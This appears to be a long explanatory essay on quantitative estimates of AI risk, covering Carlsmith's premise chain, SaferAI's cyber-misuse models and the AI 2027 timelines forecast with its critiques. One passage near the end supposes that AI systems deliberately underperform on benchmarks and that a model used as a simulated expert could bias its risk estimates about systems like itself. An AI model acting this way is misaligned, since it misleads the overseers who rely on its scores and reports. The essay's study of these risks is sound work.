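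Froolow got the headline 1.6 per cent by converting the products to odds (a probability divided by one minus itself) and taking the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. Very small values affect this average much more than they affect the ordinary mean, which was about 9.65 per cent for Froolow's 5,000 products. The headline figure's match with the worked example is a coincidence. For the worked example with independent premises, Froolow's method gives about 0.07 per cent, the same as the median.

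For a question about the probability of catastrophe, the ordinary mean is the right one. If someone repeatedly chose one of the 64 combinations at random and let events take their course, catastrophe would follow 1.6 per cent of the time, not 0.07 per cent. The MTAIR team made this objection using the formula

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean and cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. If the covariance is zero, greater uncertainty about *x* and *y* doesn't change the mean of their product, as long as their own means stay the same. When the team widened the uncertainty around Carlsmith's estimates, the median fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent while the mean hardly moved.

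Froolow had borrowed the sampling method from *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which used it to study why humans see no sign of alien civilisations. The method suits that problem because the aim was to find the probability that our galaxy contains no other civilisations, which depends on the whole distribution. If there is a 90 per cent chance that it contains none and a 10 per cent chance that it contains a million, the mean is 100,000, but an empty sky is no surprise. Froolow's products are already probabilities, and getting a single probability from them requires taking their mean.

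The apparent good news also depends on how someone frames the argument. If catastrophe is the default and humanity has to solve six problems to avoid it, the same sampling makes survival look unlikely in most simulated worlds, so greater uncertainty seems to make the future more dangerous. According to *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, Nate Soares prefers something like this framing because many groups are building AI and any one of them could cause the disaster. Holden Karnofsky doubts that survival needs a complete plan, since people have muddled through earlier dangers without one. Sampling the premises can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how the world works.

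Another objection is that Froolow's method combines answers from different people and so treats the premises as independent, when someone who is pessimistic about one premise may well be pessimistic about the rest. When a commenter raised this, Froolow multiplied each respondent's own six answers together instead. The ordinary mean rose from about 9.6 per cent to 17.3 per cent, and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. Missing answers make the comparison inexact, but the worked example predicts an increase. Froolow accepted that the method was fragile when premises are correlated, but did not accept that this overturned the result.

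Despite these objections, the essay is right that a spread of possible risks matters to a funder deciding what to investigate, because research may reveal whether the risk is high or low. In the independent version of the worked example, learning that one premise should have a probability of 10 per cent cuts the overall risk from 1.6 to 0.3 per cent, while learning that it should be 90 per cent raises the risk to 2.8 per cent. Froolow wanted more research on whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over, because the answer accounted for much of the difference between the safe simulated worlds and the dangerous ones.

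### Whether long chains push the answer down

A more general complaint is that anyone can make a conclusion look improbable by dividing it into enough steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People are reluctant to give very high probabilities, so each extra premise tends to lower the total whether or not it adds a real obstacle. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90 per cent will get a total of at most about 53 per cent from six premises, or 12 per cent from twenty.

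The blogger titotal gives an example from American politics in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, after listing six stages of the contest and giving him a 50 per cent chance of surviving each one. Trump won, and Silver later acknowledged that his estimate had been far too low. titotal thinks Silver's most likely mistake was ignoring the correlation between stages, because a candidate who survives the early ones is probably stronger than he looked.

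The worked example shows how large this mistake can be. Suppose again that either all six premises deserve 90 per cent or all six deserve 10 per cent. The probability of the first premise is 50 per cent. If it comes true, that is strong evidence for the 90 per cent case, so the probability of the second is 82 per cent. The third is 89 per cent, and the remaining three are each about 90. Multiplying these gives the correct answer of 27 per cent. Someone who forgets to update and uses 50 per cent each time gets 1.6 per cent, which is the same calculation as Silver's. The multiplication rule is valid in both cases, but each probability must assume that the earlier premises have come true, and people find it hard to imagine that several things they doubted have already happened.

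Carlsmith agreed in his report that people may fail to update on earlier premises and that the number of premises may affect the result. He also agreed that catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI. He replied that short arguments have the opposite fault, because a single question about catastrophe can hide how many things must go wrong, and some outcomes do require many steps.

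Carlsmith also tried shorter versions of the argument. One has three premises, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again comes to about 5 per cent. Others are framed in terms of things going well, and imply about a 95 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence that the number of premises didn't distort the estimate, because he deliberately made the versions consistent. He also didn't think the exercise did much to remove bias, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises.

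Froolow's survey is a slightly better test, because respondents also estimated the total probability directly. Their direct estimates averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 18.7 per cent from the chain. Among the 14 who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 39.1 and 29.6 per cent. The chain's estimates were lower, as the critics would expect, but only by about a fifth to a quarter. Some of that difference may be legitimate, since a direct estimate can include routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out.

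### The chance that the argument itself is wrong

Every calculation so far takes the argument for granted and asks what follows from it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report giving the probability of a disaster really gives its probability if the report's argument is sound. They wrote the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

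where X is the disaster, A means that the argument is sound, and the vertical bar means "if".

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. Readers find it convincing and allow only a one-in-a-thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, they put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand. The second half of the formula, the chance that the report is flawed and disaster occurs, is then one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

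Ord and colleagues thought the chance of a serious flaw in an argument was probably higher than one in a thousand. They cited an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in top journals get, and many flawed papers never need retracting. An argument can fail through its background theory, the model built from that theory, or a miscalculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

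Their main example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster there. No human argument is reliable enough to support a figure that low. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of disaster given a flaw is only one in a billion, the total is 10⁻¹², or 10²⁸ times the calculated figure. A second, independent argument for safety helps more than making the first one more precise, because both arguments would have to be wrong for the safety case to fail.

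The correction raises very small estimates because almost any alternative figure is higher. It could raise or lower Carlsmith's 5 per cent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that his six premises badly misdescribe the problem. If the risk in that case is 1 per cent, the total falls to 3.8 per cent, but if it is 20 per cent, the total rises to 9.5 per cent. We can't use the premises to estimate the risk in that case, because the case assumes they are wrong. Carlsmith had similar doubts. His account felt to him like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

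Allowing for a badly built chain of premises changes the estimate more when sceptics use a long chain to dismiss the danger. Twenty premises at 50 per cent each give a risk of about one in a million. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the chain is badly built, and a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about one in 2,000, or about 500 times higher.

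## Quantitative risk models built from attack scenarios

Cyberattacks happen every day, and police forces, government agencies and security companies publish figures on them. A model of how much AI adds to next year's losses can therefore take some of its numbers from records, whereas Carlsmith had no past events from which to estimate his six premises. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, chose cybercrime as the first test of a general method for building such models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) sets out the method's six steps: choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the factors without AI, pick indicators of what an AI system can do, ask experts how AI changes each factor, and combine the estimates by random sampling. The result is a distribution of losses, which gives, for example, the chance that one kind of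 attack causes more than $50 million of damage in a year.

### From a scenario to a yearly loss

A scenario here combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from hobbyists to the most capable states, on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. Murray and colleagues started from lists that allow 560 combinations and kept a few that were common in the past, looked realistic and gave AI a noticeable role. This selection favours familiar attacks over ones that only AI makes possible, which they think is defensible because they are looking only twelve months ahead.

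Every scenario then uses the same formula:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The figures below are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, low | With AI, best guess | With AI, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 80 | 120 | 240 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Probability of success | 2% | 1% | 3% | 8% |
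| Damage per success | $200,000 | $100,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |

Without AI, the groups make 1,000 attempts, 20 succeed, and the loss is $4 million. With AI, the best guesses give 1,800 attempts, 54 successes and a loss of $13.5 million. The total loss more than triples, even though no factor rises by more than half. The difference between the two totals is the effect of uplift, the increase in an actor's ability to cause harm from using AI.

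Multiplying all the low values gives $800,000, and multiplying all the high ones gives $576 million, a range too wide to be much use. Murray and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo simulation (repeated random sampling), as Froolow did, but they draw each factor from a distribution fitted to its range. If the factors vary independently, extreme values seldom coincide, so about nine in ten totals fall between roughly $7 million and $60 million.

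The average total is about $27 million, twice the figure from the best guesses, because each range stretches further above its best guess than below. In the distribution that Murray and colleagues use for quantities, the mean is

(low + 4 × best guess + high) / 6

so the mean damage per success is $350,000, not $250,000. The high end of a range, which is usually the hardest part to estimate, can therefore have a large effect on the expected loss.

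### Splitting an attack into steps

The probability of success is the most complicated factor, and Murray and colleagues break it down with a procedure much like fault tree analysis. To draw a fault tree, engineers start from the failure they want to avoid and work backwards to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, so their probabilities multiply. An OR gate joins alternatives, any one of which is enough.

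Suppose an attacker can try two ways into a company's network, which work 20 and 25 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75), or 40 per cent. The attacker then has a 25 per cent chance of escaping detection and, after that, a 30 per cent chance of doing the damage. The whole attack therefore succeeds 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3 per cent of the time, which is the best guess in the table.

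An event tree runs in the other direction, starting from an event and branching wherever the outcome could differ. After a successful attack, the company might have an 80 per cent chance of recovering within days and losing $100,000, and a 20 per cent chance of being offline for weeks and losing $850,000. The weighted average is the $250,000 in the table. Nuclear engineers were the first to use both kinds of tree on a large scale.

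Splitting an attack into smaller steps gives experts easier questions, and a narrow step is easier to match with a test of one AI ability. But a tree contains only the routes its author thought of. If the tree omitted a third way into the network that worked 10 per cent of the time, the actual chance of getting in would be 46 per cent, not 40. Modellers can add a "leak" term for such omissions, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also warn that experts may imagine different mechanisms when they estimate small steps, in which case the combined estimate may not describe any coherent attack. Where good data exist on how often a stage succeeds but not on how it succeeds, they do not split it.

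### Linking test scores to uplift

The estimates for the case without AI come from crime statistics, case studies and incident reports, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. A specialist reviews each model. To test the reviews, Murray and colleagues sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, having secretly falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it tested only one person. Reviewers who are shown a finished number may also stay too close to it when the error is less obvious.

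Measuring uplift directly requires trials in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. These trials are expensive and go out of date quickly, so SaferAI uses two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that researchers can run cheaply on any AI system. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind found in security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Neither benchmark tests how well a system deceives people, although some of the scenarios depend on deception.

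Nobody has data connecting benchmark scores to the success of real crimes. SaferAI therefore uses expert elicitation, a set procedure for collecting numerical judgements from specialists. The experts look at a benchmark task and assume it is the hardest one an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten. They then estimate a factor, such as how likely a certain kind of criminal group is to complete one step with that system's help. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a curve relating benchmark performance to the factor. AI systems don't solve tasks strictly in order of difficulty, so a system's position on the curve is approximate.

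The procedure follows the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives four numbers for every question: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies within the range. Asking for the confidence separately is supposed to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their reasons as a group and privately revise their numbers, which the organisers combine. A model with ten factors and five tasks needs 50 such judgements from each expert. Murray and colleagues estimate that a single model takes up to a month of part-time work.

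The last step is to put the experts' answers into a Bayesian network, the kind of diagram that Meyer's software produced from written arguments. Arrows run from the benchmark scores at the top to the factors that depend on them, so entering a score changes those factors' distributions. Each simulated total uses one expert's answers for every factor. This keeps an expert's pessimistic answers together, unlike the sampling in Froolow's survey, which mixed answers from different people.

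### What the cyber study found

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a leading state. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, in which criminals use ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) against small companies. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave estimates while playing five different experts, and one human specialist checked its uplift figures for implausible values.

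In seven of the nine scenarios, expected losses were higher when attackers had the best AI systems of October 2025 than when they had none. Those systems solved 55 per cent of Cybench tasks and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench tasks. Expected losses were higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve nearly every task in both benchmarks.

The reliability of these results depends largely on the simulated experts, whom Murray and colleagues compared with the human ones on the small-company scenario. The simulated estimates of probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15 per cent. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70 per cent lower. Three of the four factors in the formula are quantities, and if all three were 70 per cent too low, the total would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent,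 of the human figure. The actual gap in the increase in total risk could exceed a factor of ten, despite the close agreement on probabilities.

The human answers are not a reliable standard for comparison either. The nine experts also disagreed most about quantities, and their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. One expert gave a value with AI that was a third of the value without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The language model sometimes estimated less uplift from a system that could solve a harder task, even though that system could by definition solve the easier ones too.

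The two scenarios in which AI seemed to reduce losses were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts predicted that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, and this alone can lower an average. Suppose the baseline for some quantity has a low of 10, a best guess of 20 and a high of 200, which gives a mean of 48. If the estimate with AI has a low of 15, a best guess of 25 and a high of 40, the mean falls to 26 even though the best guess has risen. At least part of the apparent benefit to defenders is therefore a side effect of the kind of ranges the language model produced.

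Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help with relative and directional questions, such as which risks to deal with first. That seems right for the scenario with human experts but slightly too optimistic for the other eight, because the fault that reversed the direction of change in two scenarios could also distort a ranking.

Many company safety policies address whether AI lets less skilled people do what only experts could do before. In the nine models, AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, and none of the four factors was the main cause of higher losses in every model. A company that tests only whether its system improves the quality of attacks could miss an increase in their number. The experts' disagreements show that research would be most useful on how many people would attack, how often,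 and how much damage they would do. These were the largest uncertainties, and benchmarks measure technical skill instead.

Benchmarks also differ in how well they inform expert estimates. The human estimates of uplift rose faster across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. This might be because real flaws are better evidence about real attacks, or just because the five chosen BountyBench tasks covered a wider range of difficulty. Trying more tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

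### Agreement on the inputs

A more basic objection is that modellers ask experts only for the inputs to a model like this, not how those inputs affect each other. Suppose two experts both accept the best guesses in the invented example, provided everything else in the scenario stays fixed. One thinks higher profits will soon attract three times as many criminal groups, so she expects a loss of $40.5 million. The other thinks companies will respond by improving their security and halving the success rate, so he expects $6.75 million. The model gives $13.5 million, and its uncertainty range may be narrow because the experts agreed on every number. The range doesn't reflect that both experts disagree with the modeller about how the factors interact.

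If experts agree on all the inputs but not on the total, at least some of them must reject the model's structure. Their agreement on the inputs is then no evidence that the structure is right, and the output doesn't show their disagreement about the total, which asking them directly would have revealed.

Defenders of narrow questions can reply that people asked for a total may be imagining quite different attacks, so some of their disagreement is confusion about the question. A security team also can't tell from a single number which step to defend. Murray and colleagues see merit on both sides. They accept that broad questions let experts use knowledge that a detailed model leaves out.

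Each approach can be used to check the other, as in Froolow's survey. If SaferAI's experts also estimated the total loss, a large gap between their estimates and the model's output would be a reason to look for what is missing from the model. The experts could also draw their own version of the diagram, though this would lengthen an already long task.

### A network for setting thresholds

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) starts from a different problem, the imprecision of the thresholds at which AI companies promise to add safeguards. Most of these thresholds depend on words like "meaningful" or "significant" and give no probabilities. A few are more exact, such as the one from the company Magic, which included a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks.

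Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network whose final node gives the probability that the risk is low, medium, high or intolerable. The network would take into account many factors that affect a threshold, including attackers' behaviour and defences, and could combine evidence about several kinds of attack. SaferAI instead follows one attack from beginning to end and calculates a loss.

A Bayesian network is also useful for reasoning from an outcome back to its likely causes. Suppose 20 per cent of attackers use a capable AI system and succeed 30 per cent of the time, while the rest succeed 10 per cent of the time. Overall, 14 per cent of attacks succeed. If an attack has succeeded, the probability that the attacker used such a system is 0.06/0.14, or 43 per cent. In a larger network, the same calculation can show which combination of causes is most likely to raise the risk above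 a threshold.

The network can also update an expert's opinion as evidence arrives. Jackson and colleagues suggest weighting each opinion as though it came from a certain number of past cases. If an expert's estimate of 30 per cent counts as ten cases, it is equivalent to three successes in ten. Twelve successes in 20 new tests would then raise the estimate to 15 out of 30, or 50 per cent. If the opinion had counted as 100 cases, the same tests would raise it only to 35 per cent.

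Jackson and colleagues argue that such a network can model a catastrophe without a history of catastrophes. It can produce an estimate, but without new tests the estimate in this example stays at 30 per cent whatever the weight, so the network only records the expert's opinion. They favour starting with cybersecurity partly because it has more data than other areas of AI risk. They also say that society must decide what level of risk is intolerable, because no statistical method can.

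### Bands instead of exact probabilities

The SaferAI method examines a few scenarios in detail. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover a wide range of risks instead, because they think a rough answer about the most important risks is worth more than a precise one about a minor risk. Assessors work through a long list of an AI system's abilities, areas of knowledge, means of acting on the world and possible effects on society. For each item, they ask what harm could follow if it were as strong as is plausible. They consider harms from mistakes and harms from competence, where a system succeeds at something nobody wanted.

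The assessors then place the severity and likelihood of each harm in broad bands, often an order of magnitude wide, and write down their evidence and assumptions. A likelihood band might run from 1 to 10 per cent, which avoids the false precision of giving a figure like 3.7 per cent for something that has never happened.

Probability bands get wider when assessors multiply them. Murray and colleagues report that Wisakanto and colleagues break likelihood into three probabilities: that a capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm. Suppose an assessor puts these at 10 to 100 per cent, 1 to 10 per cent and 1 to 10 per cent. The product is between 0.001 and 1 per cent, a thousandfold range. The assessor can tell that the risk is below a limit of 5 per cent, but not whether it is below 0.1 per cent. The method therefore suits a first search across many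 dangers. Assessors could then use a more detailed model to examine those that come near a limit.

Breadth also adds work. Murray and colleagues think the procedure could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios, and assessors still have to decide which ones are worth examining. Two teams using the same list could reasonably choose different scenarios, though the written record would at least let a third team see why.

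### Problems the modellers have not solved

In September 2026, people who had worked on all three approaches published *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a joint account of what was still missing. The paper drew on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Its criticisms carry some weight because many of them apply to its authors' own work.

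Validation is the most serious problem, because there are no past AI catastrophes to compare a model with. Even for ordinary cybercrime, estimates of damage vary widely between sources, and incident reports seldom record whether the attacker used AI. As AI becomes part of everyday software, recent attacks made without it will also become harder to find, so the baseline will become less reliable.

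Modellers can partially test these models. They can change an input and see how much the result moves, which shows where a mistake would matter most, though a model can be stable and still be wrong. They can also predict the result of an uplift trial before researchers run it. SaferAI already has one prediction that can be checked against real attacks. One of its ransomware models implies a substantial rise in attacks per criminal group once AI systems solve nearly all of BountyBench, and Murray and colleagues expect the rise to be large enough for security companies to notice. Checking this would be close to the comparison with data that Cowen asked for. A rise would be only moderate support for the model, because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time, but if AI systems reached that level and no rise followed, that would be strong evidence against it.

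The SaferAI models also leave out feedback loops. They assume defences stay the same as attackers get better tools, but companies respond to losses, and attackers respond to the companies. A standard Bayesian network can't represent this directly because its arrows can't form a loop. Modellers can make a copy of the network for each month and let January's losses affect February's defences, but every copy needs more estimates. A node with three yes-or-no causes needs a probability for each of eight combinations, and one with ten needs 1,024. Workshop participants preferred to update models whenever something important changed, such as the release of a much more capable AI system, but doubted that the field had enough people to keep up.

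The nine scenarios cover a small part of cybercrime, which is itself a small part of AI risk, so several participants regarded current results as lower bounds. A lower bound can show that a danger is already too large, or help a company choose between two safeguards, but it can't show that an AI system is safe. The results also may not be lower bounds. Leaving out scenarios and rare but enormous attacks makes the total too low, but Murray and colleagues also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions could make the estimates for the chosen scenarios too high.

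The number of correlations between factors also grows quickly. A model with *n* factors has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five factors make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Most current models treat the factors as independent. According to the workshop paper, this is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. Making several factors depend on the same benchmark score captures part of this, but not the tendency of more criminals to attempt an attack that has become more likely to succeed. Experts could estimate all 45 correlations, but poor estimates might add more error than they remove, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a good reason to keep models small.

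If an AI system scores lower on a benchmark than it could, because the testers made too little effort or the system deliberately held back, every factor that depends on the score will be too low. This could cause correlated errors across all the risk models. A language model used as an expert to estimate the danger from systems like itself may also share their blind spots, and a more capable one might have reasons to bias its answer. The workshop paper recommends testing simulated experts much more thoroughly and keeping humans involved.

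The paper favours having several groups build models with different structures and compare them, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do, because a single model is unlikely to overcome all these problems. Two models' estimates of the yearly loss might differ tenfold while both show that one safeguard prevents more damage than another, which may be all that a security team needs to know. Levins's condition still applies, though, and two models that both hold defences fixed could easily agree only because they share that flawed assumption.

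## Simulations that forecast AI progress, and what inspection of one found

Nobody has yet compared SaferAI's models with the attacks they predict. A forecast of when AI will reach some ability is easier to test, because we can check whether the ability has arrived by the forecast date, and the best-known forecast of this kind came with its code. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the story's first big step will happen, the arrival of a "superhuman coder". A company has one when 5 per cent of its computing power could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as its best engineer. The model produces a distribution of dates, not a probability of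 harm, so it can support only the early part of an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### From task length to a date

The simpler of the model's two versions starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and found how long a task could be before an AI system's success rate dropped below 80 per cent. In early 2025 the best public system could manage tasks that take people 15 minutes.

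Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that the length of tasks AI systems could complete was doubling every 4.5 months, a compromise between the seven-month doubling time since 2019 and the 3.5-month one since 2024. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks that take a person 1.5 months, while Lifland chose ten years because he made more allowance for the gap between METR's tests and real work. They added a few months for making the system fast and cheap, then shortened the total because AI would be helping to develop its successors. Most of these inputs were ranges, from which the program repeatedly drew values. Both median forecasts for the arrival of a superhuman coder were 2027, with an 80 per cent range of 2025 to 2039 for Lifland and 2025 to 2033 for Jurkovic.

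The forecasters' preferred version starts when AI systems match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, and adds the time needed to close the gaps between that test and the real job. Lifland's median estimates were 18 months to reach month-long tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made tests, 1.4 for handling several projects at once, 1.7 for specialised skills, 6.9 for cost and speed, and 5.5 for anything they had forgotten. These add up to 42.5 months at the 2024 pace of progress, before any speed-up from AI.

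This version gave medians of 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own estimates into it and got 2032. For example, they expected it to take 18 months before AI could work without ready-made tests, while Jurkovic expected three months. Allowing for factors outside the model, such as government intervention, moved the forecasts to 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, the story's date was the most likely single year at the time of publication, but their medians were later.

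### Shrinking doubling times

Lifland and Jurkovic gave a probability of 40 to 45 per cent to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next about 3.6, and so on. The time needed for *n* doublings is

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total never passes 45 months, the time that ten doublings would take at the original speed. Infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so the length of task that AI can complete becomes infinite around the end of 2028, whatever the starting point. The table leaves out the model's other adjustments and uses a year of 2,000 working hours.

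| Start and target | Doublings needed | Months at a constant 4.5 each | Months if each takes 10% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 | 29.3 |
| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16.3 | 73 | 36.9 |
| 15 nanoseconds to 1.5 months | 45.8 | 206 | 44.6 |

Lifland's stricter target delays the superhuman coder by more than two years if every doubling takes the same time, but by less than eight months if each doubling is faster than the last. In the last row, AI starts out sixty billion times less capable, yet the superhuman coder arrives only 15 months later. When a Reddit user tried this on the actual code, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

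That experiment prompted a closer look by the physicist who blogs as titotal. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the curve only in words, so titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out the equation:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − 0.1t/4.5)^(−6.58)

where H₀ is the starting length and *t* is the time in months. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero and H is infinite. For 2030 the equation gives a complex number.

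The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, agreed that the nanosecond test had exposed a fault, but thought it mattered little because nobody had meant the model to start there. He also thought the model could acceptably output nonsense for dates after AI progress had run away. This defence is reasonable for the table's last row but doesn't cover the middle row, where the choice of curve halves the forecast for a start and a target that Lifland used. The limit also depends heavily on the 10 per cent figure. It is 90 months at 5 per cent and 30 months at 15 per cent. The original program used exactly 10 per cent every time it drew this curve, so its range of dates left out the uncertainty in that figure.

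### Errors, and choices without much support

One of the errors titotal found was in the part of the model where AI speeds up AI research. Run backwards, it implied that progress in early 2025 was 66 per cent faster than in 2022, though Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30 per cent faster. If AI makes research go at 1.1 times its normal speed, AI contributes only the extra 0.1, and only that part should grow as AI improves. The code made the whole 1.1 grow. Suppose the speed will be 8.5 times normal when a superhuman coder arrives. Halfway there, the two calculations give

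- intended: 1 + 0.1 × √(7.5/0.1) = 1.87
- in the code: 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1) = 3.06

A commenter under the critique suggested letting only AI's part grow. In a note added in December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that they had meant to do this and that the bug had shifted the median by about nine months.

The write-up also contained a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best humans during 2026. But titotal read the code and found that it did not contain the fit. It used dates the forecasters had entered by hand, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025. At first titotal called the write-up false on this point, then apologised after finding the hand-entered dates in one of its tables. However, titotal still thought most readers would assume the simulation used the fit.

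A graph on the website and on social media showed AI progress bending upwards towards a superhuman coder in early 2027, but it had not come from the model. Lifland had drawn a simpler curve with 15 per cent shrinkage, chosen so that it reached a superhuman coder at about the right time. The website's version showed one system at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out the two oldest systems. Two of the scenario's authors later plotted a new AI system on a version of this curve and presented the match as weak evidence for their forecast. This seems the worst of the faults, because comparison with new data is the main test of a forecast, and they were using a curve that the model had not produced.

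Critics also complained that the model's assumptions had weak support. Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting doubling times to shrink: a few data points suggested that progress had recently sped up, and the step from one-month to two-month tasks seemed easier for people than the step from one day to two. titotal doubted the second reason, since an amateur with good tutorials can get through a week's job but not a year's. Mowshowitz found it plausible, because anyone who can keep a project going for a year has solved most of the difficulty of keeping it going for ten. Neither had measurements to support their view. titotal also noted that the curve would take AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and asked what could cause such a jump when the model handled the speed-up from AI research separately.

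The historical data can't show which curve is right. METR had only 11 points, and titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them about equally well. By 2030, task length goes to infinity on one curve and reaches only a few months on the other. titotal then plotted the slower curve with five others, each backed by an argument of the kind the forecasters used, and the date of a superhuman coder ranged from mid-2026 to never.

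### The reply and the later models

Lifland answered for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal a $500 bounty, apologised for the graph, and dropped an argument about release delays that titotal had shown to support the opposite conclusion. But they maintained that their model was the "least bad" one available, arguing that too little evidence exists to forecast such a date by extrapolation alone, so a forecaster has to estimate important factors by judgement. They also defended their assumption that RE-Bench scores could go well above current levels. Fitting a curve to the scores with no fixed ceiling implied a maximum of about 0.5, but METR's own solutions already scored 1.0.

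Lifland had revised the model in May, before the critique appeared. The new version let the 10 per cent figure vary, and his medians moved from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030. It still gave a 25 to 40 per cent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. titotal advised making plans that can survive extreme uncertainty, and one commenter pointed out that this has to include the possibility of 2027. The critique removed much of the support for particular dates but didn't show that the early dates were wrong.

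A new model replaced the old one in December 2025. By then the forecasters were predicting a slightly easier milestone, an "automated coder", which arrives when the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded a good part of titotal's case in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, writing that relying on task length had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what length corresponded to the milestone, and disagreement about the shape of the curve led to vastly different dates.

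Their favourite replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift was 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so these estimates put the automated coder in spring 2028. Forecasts based on company revenue and on task length gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found the agreement somewhat encouraging, though he had supplied the estimates for all three forecasts.

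### Forecast and events by late 2026

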